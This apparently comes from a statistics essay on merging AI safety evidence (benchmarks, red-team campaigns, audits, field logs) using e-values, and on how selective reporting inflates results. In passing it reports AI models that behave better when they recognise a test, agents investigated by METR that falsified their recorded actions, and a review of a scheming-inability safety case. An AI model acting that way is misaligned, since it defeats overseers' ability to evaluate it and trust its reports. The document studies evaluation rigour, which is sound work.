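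Grieve's argument is persuasive for small increases, but an increase from 5% to 37% is large. The case for strict control is also stronger when the developer who benefits from approval supplies the prior. A regulator could accept a prior from an independent assessor, or ask how the conclusion changes under a more sceptical prior.

Sokolova and Sokolov report that the US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance of January 2026 allows three approaches to setting success criteria for drug trials: calibrating the false-positive rate, interpreting the posterior probability directly, or weighing the consequences of each decision.

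Repeated checking also causes problems for Bayesian rules. In a simulated trial with 20 looks at the data, Sokolova and Sokolov found that stopping as soon as the posterior probability passed 97.5% gave a false-positive rate of about 13.5%. Raising the threshold to about 99.8% reduced this rate to 2.5%, but the power was then 68.8%, compared with 72.3% for an e-process. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) notes that some Bayesian measures keep their error guarantees under optional stopping. A Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, is an e-value when each hypothesis specifies a single failure rate.

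Old data can also guide the choice of bet for the new version, without any assumption about the ratio. If the old version failed about once in 10,000 runs, the operator might bet on θ1 = 0.0001 for the new one. If the new version turns out to be much worse, the e-value tends to shrink, but the probability of approving an unsafe version is still at most 5%.

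## Combining laboratory tests, audits and field records

A hospital deciding whether to adopt a system may have a benchmark result, a red-team report, an outside audit, a log from earlier users and an engineer's opinion, all about the same version. Merging this evidence could support a direct claim about the system's failure rate, but the hospital can only merge e-values that test the same null hypothesis, in this case that the system fails in at least 1 in 1,000 runs in actual use. Most sources test something slightly different, and some don't yield an e-value at all.

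| Source | What an e-value requires | Null that it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark runs | Tasks drawn at random from a stated collection | The failure rate on that collection is at or above the limit |
| Red-team exercise | A known chance of finding a failure in an unsafe system | The system is unsafe in a way that the exercise usually detects |
| Outside audit | New data, or a p-value computed from new data | Whatever the auditor tested |
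| Field monitoring | A count of runs and recorded failures | The rate of recorded failures is at or above the limit |
| Expert judgement | Verdicts on systems known to be unsafe | The new system is like those unsafe ones |

An e-value computed from even a simple benchmark count can test the wrong rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. The developers had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but did not report how many of these were harmful. An e-value from the published figures would therefore test the share of prompts that can draw a harmful response, whereas users' exposure to harm depends on the share of responses that are harmful.

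### Red-team exercises

A red team is a group that tries to make a system fail. It chooses each attempt to provoke a failure, so the failures it finds are not a sample of those that occur in use. Suppose a system fails only on requests that contain an unusual abbreviation, which appears in one request in 10,000. A team that discovers the abbreviation could record 50 failures in 100 attempts, although the failure rate in use is a tenth of the limit. Another team could make thousands of attempts without a failure because it never thought of the abbreviation, even if the abbreviation is common at one hospital.

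The attempts also depend on one another. Kaur points out that an expert who makes a hundred attempts, each based on the results of the last, has run one trial, not a hundred. A second independent trial would have to start from the beginning, with a different operator or random seed and no information from the first.

A whole campaign can still yield an e-value if the operator knows how often it would find a failure in an unsafe system. Kaur's illustrative campaign finds a failure in 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds no failure, the likelihood ratio in favour of safety is 0.9/0.1 = 9, and if it finds one, the ratio is 0.1/0.9 = 0.11. The ratios in the paper are the inverse of these because Kaur's null hypothesis is that the risk is acceptable. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to reach a ratio of 9 in favour of a failure rate of 0.0005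 over one of 0.001.

A campaign that finds a failure in 90% of unsafe systems provides little evidence if it also finds one in 85% of acceptable systems. A clean result then has a likelihood ratio of only 0.15/0.10 = 1.5, and five clean campaigns together give 7.6. The operator could instead use an e-value that equals 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 after a clean result and 0 after a failure. This e-value is valid however acceptable systems behave, but an acceptable system would reach 10 only 15% of the time.

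The 90% figure has to come from a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their procedures succeed against them. The figure may also be too high for a model that behaves better when it detects a test. If the campaign succeeds against only half of unsafe systems, the e-value, which is either 9 or 0.11, has an expected value of 4.6 for an unsafe system.

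A clean campaign also provides little evidence about a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 unless the operator can argue that the campaign succeeds at least 90% of the time against any system that fails this often in use.

### Expert judgement

An expert's 95% confidence that a system is safe does not justify an e-value of 20, even though both suggest a 5% chance of error. An e-value must average at most 1 when the system is unsafe, but nothing limits an expert's average confidence in that case. An expert who is 95% confident that every system is safe would contribute a value of 20 for each unsafe one too.

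An expert's verdicts can produce an e-value if the expert also reviews systems known to be unsafe. Suppose an expert reviews 30 such systems and the new one without knowing which is which, and approves only the new one. If the new system were just another unsafe system of the same kind, each of the 31 would be equally likely to be the only one approved. The probability of this result would then be at most 1/31, so a score that is 31 for this result and 0 for any other is an e-value. It is hard to find 30 unsafe systems that resemble the new one closely enough.

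### Converting a reported p-value

Auditors may publish only a p-value, which an operator has to convert to an e-value before merging. Vovk and Wang use the term "calibrator" for a decreasing function that turns any p-value into an e-value. A decreasing, nonnegative function is a calibrator exactly when the area under it between 0 and 1 is at most 1. Adjusters have to meet the same condition for the same reason, with the running maximum m in place of 1/p.

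Vovk and Wang describe a family of calibrators that includes 1/(2√p). Wang (2021), in *Multiple hypothesis testing with e-values and dependence*, attributes another calibrator, 1/√p − 1, to Shafer. At p = 0.01, the first gives an e-value of 5 and the second gives 9.

| Reported p-value | 1/(2√p) | 1/√p − 1 | 1/p (not valid) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.24 | 3.47 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 9 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 15.8 | 30.6 | 1,000 |

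Converting a p-value p to an e-value of 1/p is invalid because the area under 1/p is infinite. Vovk and Wang show that no calibrator exceeds 1/p, and that one can equal it only at a single level chosen in advance, by assigning 0 to all larger p-values. For example, a rule that assigns 100 if p is at most 0.01 and 0 otherwise is valid, but an audit with p = 0.011 would then reduce any product that included it to 0.

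The bet θ1 = 0 works this way when the number of runs is fixed. An audit of 4,603 runs without a failure gives a p-value of 0.01 and an e-value of 100, but a single failure would have made the e-value 0. Converting the p-value to an e-value afterwards gives only 5 or 9 instead of 100, so an operator should ask the auditor for the raw counts or agree on the bet before the audit starts.

The operator has to choose the calibrator before seeing the p-value. Picking the larger of the two results afterwards gives an expected value of up to 1.25 under the null. If the operator chooses afterwards from the whole family κp^(κ − 1), where κ lies between 0 and 1 and κ = ½ gives the first rule, the expected value under the null can be infinite, even though the best choice at p = 0.01 gives only 7.99. Vovk and Wang warn that this maximum, known as the Vovk–Sellke bound, is not a valid e-value. An operator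 who can't decide between rules can average them in advance. Equal weights on the two rules in the table give 7 at p = 0.01, and averaging over every κ gives 4.45.

The p-value must also come from a test of the null hypothesis that the system is unsafe. Failing to reject the null that the system is safe is not evidence of safety, and applying a calibrator to that test's p-value does not change this.

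An operator who only needs a final decision may not need to convert p-values to e-values. If a p-value and an e-value are independent, the p-value divided by the e-value is itself a p-value. Under the null, given an e-value of E, the p-value is at most α × E with probability at most α × E, and this averages to at most α because the mean of E is at most 1. For example, p = 0.01 and an e-value of 2.72 give a combined p-value of 0.0037. Converting first and multiplying would give an e-value of 13.6 or 24.5, depending on the calibrator. *E-values as unnormalized weights in multiple testing* (2022) finds that dividing typically leads to more powerful procedures than the alternatives. However, the result is a p-value, which is harder to merge with later evidence.

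### When test conditions differ from use

Test designers often include some situations more frequently than users meet them, and others less. Suppose the situations fall into classes, and a run in a given class is equally likely to fail in the test and in use. Class i makes up a share ti of test runs and a share ui of runs in use, and its runs fail with probability qi. If no class is more than w times as frequent in use as in the test, then

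θuse = u1q1 + u2q2 + … ≤ w × (t1q1 + t2q2 + …) = w × θtest.

If the failure rate in use is at least θ0, the rate in the test is therefore at least θ0/w, so the operator should judge the test data against θ0/w. The bound ρ between model versions works the same way. With w = 2 and the bet θ1 = 0, the test needs 5,990 clean runs instead of 2,995 to reach an e-value of 20.

In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) derived the corresponding rule for confidence bounds, with nuclear protection systems in mind. In their example, 3,000 tests without a failure support a bound of about 0.001 at 95% confidence. The tests cover five classes of demand, but only six tests belong to the rarest class. If that class might make up 10.2% of demands in use instead of 0.2%, w is 51. The bound then rises to 0.051 by their approximation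 and 0.040 by exact calculation. The 3,000 tests would give an e-value of 1.06 instead of 20.1.

Adding tests, even of the rarest class alone, reverses most of this increase in the worst-case bound. If any of the five classes might be 10 percentage points more frequent than expected, adding 300 tests of the rarest class lowers the bound to 0.0022, and adding 300 tests of every class returns it to 0.001.

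If users meet a situation that the test leaves out, no finite w exists. Kaur notes that a clean test then places no upper limit on the failure rate in use. Kaur compared two public benchmarks of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user requests. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the requests, although they may be closer to what real attackers send. A model that recognises tests creates another such gap, because the test never includes a run that the model classifies as unobserved.

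The test can still support the claim if only a small share g of use falls outside it. In the worst case, all of those runs fail, so θuse is at most w × θtest + g. The operator then judges the test data against a limit of (θ0 − g)/w. With w = 2 and g = 0.0005, this limit is 0.00025 and the test needs 11,982 clean runs. If g is 0.001 or more, the test provides no evidence for the claim.

When an operator knows how frequent each class is in use, weighting the results is an alternative. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes this for existing test cases whose mix does not match a model of use. For an e-value, let X be ui/ti if a randomly drawn test run fails and 0 if it passes. The expected value of X is the failure rate in use, so

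1 + (θ0 − X)/(w − θ0)

has an expected value of at most 1 under the null. For a pass it equals 1/(1 − θ0/w), the same factor as before, so weighting adds nothing to a clean record. It helps when failures occur in classes that are rare in use. With w = 2, a failure in a class that is ten times rarer in use than in the test multiplies the e-value by about 0.95, whereas under the bet θ1 = 0 any failure multiplies it by 0.

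### Failures that nobody records

Field logs miss failures when users don't complain, or when staff correct an error without reporting it. Suppose staff record each failure with probability at least d, whatever happened earlier. A failure rate of at least θ0 then produces recorded failures at a rate of at least d × θ0, so the operator should test the log against d × θ0. With θ0 = 0.001 and the bet θ1 = 0, a log with no recorded failures reaches an e-value of 20 after 5,990 runs if d is one half, and after 29,956 runs if d is one tenth. The same correction works for an automated grader that misses a known share of failures.

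According to Bishop and Povyakalo, the international safety standard IEC 61508 assumes that there is an adequate way to detect failures. This is fairly easy in a nuclear plant, since each simulated incident should shut down the reactor. Detecting failures is much harder with an assistant whose wrong advice may look plausible.

An operator can estimate d by planting known failures and counting how many of them staff record. If staff record 60 of 100, the lower confidence limit for d is about 0.497. This limit has a 2.5% chance of being too high, so keeping the total error probability at 5% requires a threshold of 40, as it does when the operator estimates ρ from data. The estimate assumes that real failures are as easy to notice as the planted ones.

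Logs can also lack the detail needed to decide what counts as a failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can override a self-driving car. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, the log doesn't show whether braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. Some logs record that the monitor was wrong but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. In a Bayesian analysis, Salako and Muhammad found that such logs can support "dangerously optimistic conclusions" even when assessors try to use them conservatively. For an e-value about missed dangers alone, counting every unclassified error as a missed danger is safe because it can only lower the e-value.

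### A benchmark, an audit and a field record

Suppose an operator has three sources of evidence about one model version. The developer ran a benchmark of 4,000 tasks without a failure. An outside auditor tested the system on a random sample of archived requests and published only a p-value of 0.01 for the null hypothesis that the failure rate is at least 0.001. The field log shows one failure in 10,000 later runs. For the benchmark and the log, the operator bets on a failure rate of one tenth of the limit being tested.

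| Source | Assumptions | Limit tested | E-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | No situation is more than twice as frequent in use; the scorer catches every failure | 0.0005 | 6.05 |
| Audit | The archive matches use; the auditor catches every failure; the operator chose 1/(2√p) in advance | 0.001 | 5 |
| Field log | Staff record each failure with probability at least one half | 0.0005 | 9.01 |

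The developer took the benchmark tasks from the same archive as the auditor, so some requests may appear in both. The operator therefore averages the developer's and auditor's e-values, which gives 5.53. If the later field runs are independent of both, the operator can multiply this average by their e-value of 9.01 to get 49.8. All three e-values are for the same null hypothesis, so the product supports the claim that the failure rate in use is below 0.001.

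The next table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row.

| Change | Merged e-value |
|---|---|
| None | 49.8 |
| The operator had chosen 1/√p − 1 for the audit | 67.8 |
| The benchmark leaves out common situations, so it counts as 1 | 27.0 |
| All three sources may be dependent, so the operator averages them | 6.69 |
| Staff may record only a quarter of failures | 5.24 |
| No adjustments, the audit counts as 100, and the operator multiplies everything | about 3 million |

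The last row shows how misleading an uncorrected product can be. The result still depends heavily on the field log, so an operator who is unsure what share of failures staff record would do better to study that than to extend the benchmark.

If the operator suspects that the assumptions behind one source are wrong but doesn't know which source, the operator can merge each pair of sources and take the lowest result. This is valid for the same reason that using the smallest e-value is valid for a claim about every site. The pairs give 54.5, 45.0 and 5.53, so the evidence falls short of 20 if any one source might be invalid.

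### Merging evidence in published safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence for AI safety cases into seven families, including test results, expert judgement, formal methods and field data. As of October 2026, a brief search found no published AI safety case that merges e-values, although it could have missed one.

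Kaur calculates an "evidential ceiling" for a single source, which is the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between acceptable and elevated risk, given a fixed testing budget. A clean benchmark of 520 prompts can shift the odds between failure rates of 0.0005 and 0.001 by a factor of only 1.30. The largest of the eight evaluation suites Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, fewer than the 2,995 clean runs needed to set a limit of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate. A limit of 1 in 100 needs only 299, and seven of the eight suites have that many. If one possible failure rate is twice the other and the higher is below about 14 in a million, even a clean result on 100,000 prompts could not double the odds in favor of the lower rate.

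Kaur suggests that if every source had a known ceiling, a safety case that claimed more confidence than its sources could jointly provide would be unsound. Kaur leaves open how to add up ceilings from different kinds of evidence. E-values partly answer this when independent sources test a common null. Multiplying the e-values multiplies their ceilings, while an average of the e-values can never exceed the highest ceiling. This doesn't help when the sources test different nulls. Kaur also warns that a model might settle on a single strategy once it recognises a test. All the results would then depend on that one choice, and further tests of the same kind would add little.

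The reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming-inability case tried to weigh its evidence by asking how much more likely each result would be if the claim were true. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* explains that they reported verbal ratings instead of numbers because the likelihoods were highly subjective and the items of evidence were "overlapping and non-independent". The main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results would carry over to deployment. The reviewers found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model lacks top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks such stealth in deployment.

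Averaging e-values would have dealt with the overlap, but it can't extend the narrow claim to the broad one. That would require something like a bound w, which nobody can justify without knowing how the tasks relate to deployment.

Reynolds makes this point about evidence in general. An argument that uses the conclusion of one inference as the premise of another can be unsound even if each inference is sound. The two have to match in the system, population, conditions, outcome and period they describe, unless separate evidence connects them. For example, vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because of how the tools were built, but a later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

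Reynolds also warns that summary scores can remove differences needed for a later inference. An operator who receives only an overall benchmark score can't weight the results by how often each situation occurs in use. In other cases, a study of actual use may make the benchmark unnecessary. If staff in the worked example had recorded every failure, the field log alone would have given an e-value of about 814.

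## Choosing what enters the pool

In the example of the benchmark, the audit and the field log, the merged value of 49.8 is valid only if the operator would have used all three sources whatever they showed. It would be much weaker evidence if the operator had also looked at a second field log, found six failures and left it out.

An operator may decide to collect more data because of earlier results, but may not leave out results after seeing them. A stream the operator decides not to run counts as a factor of 1, which cannot raise the expected value of the product. Hiding a stream after running it also replaces its e-value with 1, but this happens only when the e-value was low, and replacing low values while keeping high ones pushes the expected value above 1.

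### Ten streams, some of them hidden

Suppose ten independent streams each have an e-value of 4 with probability 1/4 under the null, and 0 otherwise. If the developer reports only the streams with an e-value of 4, each stream multiplies the product by 4 with probability 1/4 and leaves it unchanged with probability 3/4. The expected factor per stream is therefore 1.75, and the expected product is 1.75^10, or about 269. The product exceeds 20 if at least three streams have an e-value of 4, since 4^3 = 64, and the probability of at least three is 47%.

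| What the developer does | Expected pooled value | Chance of reaching 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs all ten streams and multiplies every e-value | 1 | about 1 in a million |
| Runs them in turn, stops at the first 0 or at 64, and reports everything | 1 | 1.6% |
| Runs them in turn until 64, but starts again from 1 after each 0 and reports only the latest attempt | 8.2 | 9.6% |
| Runs all ten and reports only the e-values of 4 | 269 | 47% |

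In the second row, earlier results decide whether the next stream runs, but the guarantee still holds, as it does under accumulation bias. The developer in the third row can easily describe the failed attempts as pilot tests and so may not feel dishonest, but has still left them out of the pool because of their results.

Hiding results has a similar effect on the failure-rate test. Suppose a system whose failure rate is at the limit is run 1,000 times at each of ten independent sites, with the bet θ1 = 0. If the developer reports only the sites with no failures, the product of their e-values reaches 20 about 77% of the time. A system that fails at twice the limit still passes 14% of the time.

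Averaging gives no protection if the average covers only the reported sites. With 2,995 runs per site, every clean site has an e-value of 20, so reporting only clean sites gives an average of 20 whenever at least one of the ten is clean. A system at the limit has a 40% chance of this.

Researchers call this the file-drawer effect, after the drawers where unpublished studies supposedly end up. *Publication Bias (The "File-Drawer Problem") in Scientific Inference* (Scargle, 1999) argues that under almost any reasonable model of selective publication, a few missing studies are enough to cause significant bias. Scargle criticises a popular calculation of how many missing studies it would take to overturn a result, because it treats those studies as an unbiased sample. In the ten-stream example, an assessor who made this mistake would assume that the hidden e-values averaged 1, when all of them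 are 0.

An analyst who knows the reporting rule can correct for it. *Selective inference with a randomized response* (2015) considers results that researchers report only if they exceed a cut-off, and compares each with its distribution among reported results. One way to do this for an e-value is to divide it by its expected value under the null, given that the developer reports it. In the ten-stream example this gives 4/4 = 1, so a favourable report provides no evidence against the null.

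A more cautious bet leaves some evidence after correcting for selective reporting. Suppose a site makes 4,000 runs with θ1 = 0.0005 and reports its e-value only if it is above 1, which requires at most two failures. For a system at the limit, the reported e-values average 2.84. Dividing a clean record's e-value of 7.40 by this average leaves about 2.6. Outsiders seldom know the reporting rule this precisely.

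### The best of several results

The largest of K e-values can have an expected value as high as K. Suppose one of K sites, chosen at random with equal probability, gets an e-value of K and the others get 0. Each site's e-value has an expected value of K × 1/K = 1, but the largest is always K. The expected value of the largest can't exceed K, because the largest e-value is never more than the sum of all K, and the sum has an expected value of at most K.

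Anyone who picks the best site afterwards must therefore divide its e-value by K. In the earlier example, the patient chose a hospital from an advertisement for the best of five sites, so the advertised e-value of 36.7 would count as only 7.3. To use the higher adjusted value of 18.3, the patient would also need to know the e-values of the other four sites.

If all K e-values are available and the claim is only that at least one null is false, averaging them is better than dividing the largest by K. In their dark-energy analysis, Kim and colleagues averaged the e-values from seven redshift bins when they looked for the bin with the strongest evidence. The largest e-value was 4.25. Dividing it by seven would give 0.61, while the average was 1.52, still far below the threshold of 20.

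The K results need not come from different sites. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) warns that missing evaluation details make it possible to cherry-pick results, especially since small changes in prompts or formatting can considerably change a model's performance. An operator who tries ten prompt formats and publishes only the best result has taken the largest of ten e-values, even if the other nine seemed like routine debugging.

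### Weights, bets and merging rules

Choosing the weights of an average after seeing the e-values is the same problem, because the most favourable choice puts all the weight on the largest. Even using earlier results to set the weights of later ones can be invalid when the dependence is unknown. Suppose the first of three releases reveals which of the other two will have an e-value of 2 and which will have 0. An analyst who puts half the weight on the first release and half on the one that will have 2 gets an expected value of ½ × 1 + ½ × 2 = 1.5. With sequential e-values, the analyst may let stakes depend on the past because each e-value is valid given that past, but here the second and third are not.

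The analyst must also choose the bet before seeing the data it applies to. Suppose an analyst waits until a site has made 3,000 runs and then sets θ1 to the observed failure rate, or to the limit if the observed rate is higher. For a system at the limit, the resulting number has an expected value of about 2.2. This does no visible harm at one site, because the number reaches 20 only if no run fails, which still has a probability of 5%. But if the analyst does the same at five independent sites and multiplies the numbers, the product reaches 20 about 23% of the time.

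The choice of bet can change the e-value greatly. Kim and colleagues tried seven descriptions of how dark energy might change, and the e-values for DESI's second release ranged from 4.81 to 297, with four passing 20. An equal-weight average of the seven would be about 82. That average would have been valid if they had fixed the list before the release, but they chose even their main description only after the data were public.

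The larger of the product and the average is not a valid e-value, even though each is valid for independent sites. With five sites at the limit, 1,000 runs each and θ1 = 0, its expected value is 1.98, above the maximum of 1. A mixture fixed in advance, such as half the product plus half the average, has an expected value of at most 1 whenever the product does. The half-and-half mixture is 75.8 if all five sites are clean and 1.09 if one has an e-value of 0.

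The analyst can also influence the result by choosing how to divide the data. Chugg and colleagues note that multiplying e-values from separate batches may not give the same number as one e-value designed for all the data. The two agree when the analyst uses one fixed bet on passes and failures, but they may differ when each batch has its own bet, so the analyst has to choose the division beforehand too.

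### Limits and thresholds

The failure-rate limit is a partial exception. With θ1 = 0, a record of 1,000 clean runs gives an e-value of 2.72 against a limit of 0.001, but about 20.2 against 0.003. The operator may switch to the weaker claim that fewer than 3 runs in 1,000 fail. If that claim is false, the true rate is at least 0.003, and the e-value against the true rate is at least as large as the one against 0.003. A false claim therefore requires the e-value against the true rate to reach 20, which happens with probability at most 5% however the operator picks the limit. The same holds for any bet fixed in advance. An operator who quotes the e-value without the new limit would still mislead readers.

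Changing the definition of a failure is different, because the possible definitions don't form a scale from strict to loose. If an operator counts ten kinds of error separately and then claims safety for the kind that never occurred, they have again picked the best of ten results.

The operator can also choose the threshold after seeing the data, if they accept the weaker guarantee about the expected penalty that Hartog and Lei use. Ramdas and Wang stress that the operator must then use the same e-value for every threshold. They add that ordinary p-values don't allow the threshold to be chosen this way, so even p = 0.0001 does not justify a rejection at the 5% level unless the operator set that level beforehand.

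### Choosing the model version afterwards

A developer may test ten candidate versions and release the one with the best record. If all ten have a failure rate exactly at the limit and each makes 2,995 independent runs, there is a 40% chance that at least one e-value reaches 20. The developer could divide the winner's e-value by ten, or use the first round only to choose a candidate and then test it on fresh runs. With θ1 = 0, dividing by ten requires 5,296 clean runs from the winner, while a fresh test requires the usual 2,995.

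Choosing a different version for each test is worse because the factors multiply. If a developer has three versions and reports the best one on each of five independent benchmarks, the product can have an expected value as high as 3^5 = 243. The pooled number also doesn't describe any one system. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes an interview in which Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

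### Registering streams and counting the missing ones

The most direct remedy is a public register in which the operator lists every stream before its data arrive. Each entry should give the model version, number of runs, definition of a failure, bet, weight and reporting deadline. The register should also state the merging rule. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) similarly proposes that developers publicly register in advance an indicative set of results that would signal a substantial rise in chemical or biological risk. It found that developers vary considerably in how they report tests for these risks.

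With a register, an assessor doesn't need to know what the developer would have done if the results had been worse. Chugg and colleagues retell a well-known example of an engineer whose voltmeter reads only up to 10. None of her readings reaches 10, yet the correct p-value depends on whether she would have switched to another meter if one had. A likelihood ratio doesn't depend on this. Similarly, if five registered sites all report clean records, the product of their e-values, 149, is valid even if the developer would have hidden a failure. Without a register, an assessor can't tell whether the five clean sites were the only ones or were selected from twenty.

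A register doesn't show tests run before registration. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. The developer could privately run 20 batches of 1,000 prompts, register three clean ones and run them again, giving e-values whose product is 20.1. Even for a system at the limit, at least three of 20 independent batches will be clean 99% of the time. To prevent this, an outsider could draw the prompts after registration.

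The register is useful only if the assessor counts a missing stream as 0. An e-value can't be lower than 0, so a developer then can't raise a product or an average by withholding a result. Counting a missing stream as 1 would reproduce the 47% error rate in the ten-stream example. The deadline matters for rules whose stakes depend on earlier e-values, since a developer might otherwise withdraw an early result after seeing later ones.

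Counting missing streams as 0 treats a site that lost its records in a power cut like one that hid a failure. If 20 sites each have a 2% chance of losing their records, the product will be 0 about a third of the time from lost records alone. A missing record lowers an average or a partial stake less, but losing one clean site's record out of five can still make a result that would have passed fall short.

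Fixing the weights in advance removes another choice, but only for data that nobody has seen. Kim and colleagues chose their DESI weights after the first two releases were public, and they point out that their guarantee covers the whole sequence of releases, not the third release given the values already known from the first two. Even if the third release were independent of the others, Markov's inequality would only guarantee that, under the null, it has at most a 6.5% chance of bringing the total to 20.

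### When the developer runs the sites and reports the pool

These choices are hardest to check when one company runs the tests, keeps the logs and publishes the merged number. *GardenBench* (2026) says that model providers often publish their own evaluations selectively, citing studies from 2025 and 2026, and that outside researchers have reported lower scores on some benchmarks than the models' creators did. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting evaluations, also lists selective testing and disclosure among the problems with current practice. Outsiders cannot easily tell how often this happens because a withheld result usually leaves no public trace.

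Developers sometimes have an incentive to report low scores, as when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* describes developers who deliberately understate a model's capability, for instance to avoid safety regulation. A developer who tries several ways of drawing out the ability and reports only the least successful is also selecting the most favourable of several results.

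Some of these choices would no longer be the developer's if an outside party also held the records. Each site could send its results to the developer and an independent office simultaneously, so that neither could quietly remove a site later. If the logs are confidential, the developer could instead publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each log when the test ends, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the log. The developer could still refuse to show the log to an auditor, but the stream would then count as 0.

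Custody can't show that a log was accurate when the office received it. The agents that METR investigated had falsified some of their recorded actions, and a fingerprint of the log would only have shown that those false entries hadn't changed since it was taken. The office also has to trust the developer's account of which model produced the runs, unless it can check the model files or run the tests itself.

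The office's discretion also needs limits, because the office could favour a developer by excusing a missing site after seeing the other results. A safety programme could divide the work as the BCG vaccine collaboration did. One group would admit sites and rule on missing reports without knowing the results, and another would compute the e-values. A developer that pays both groups may still be able to choose who does this work next time.
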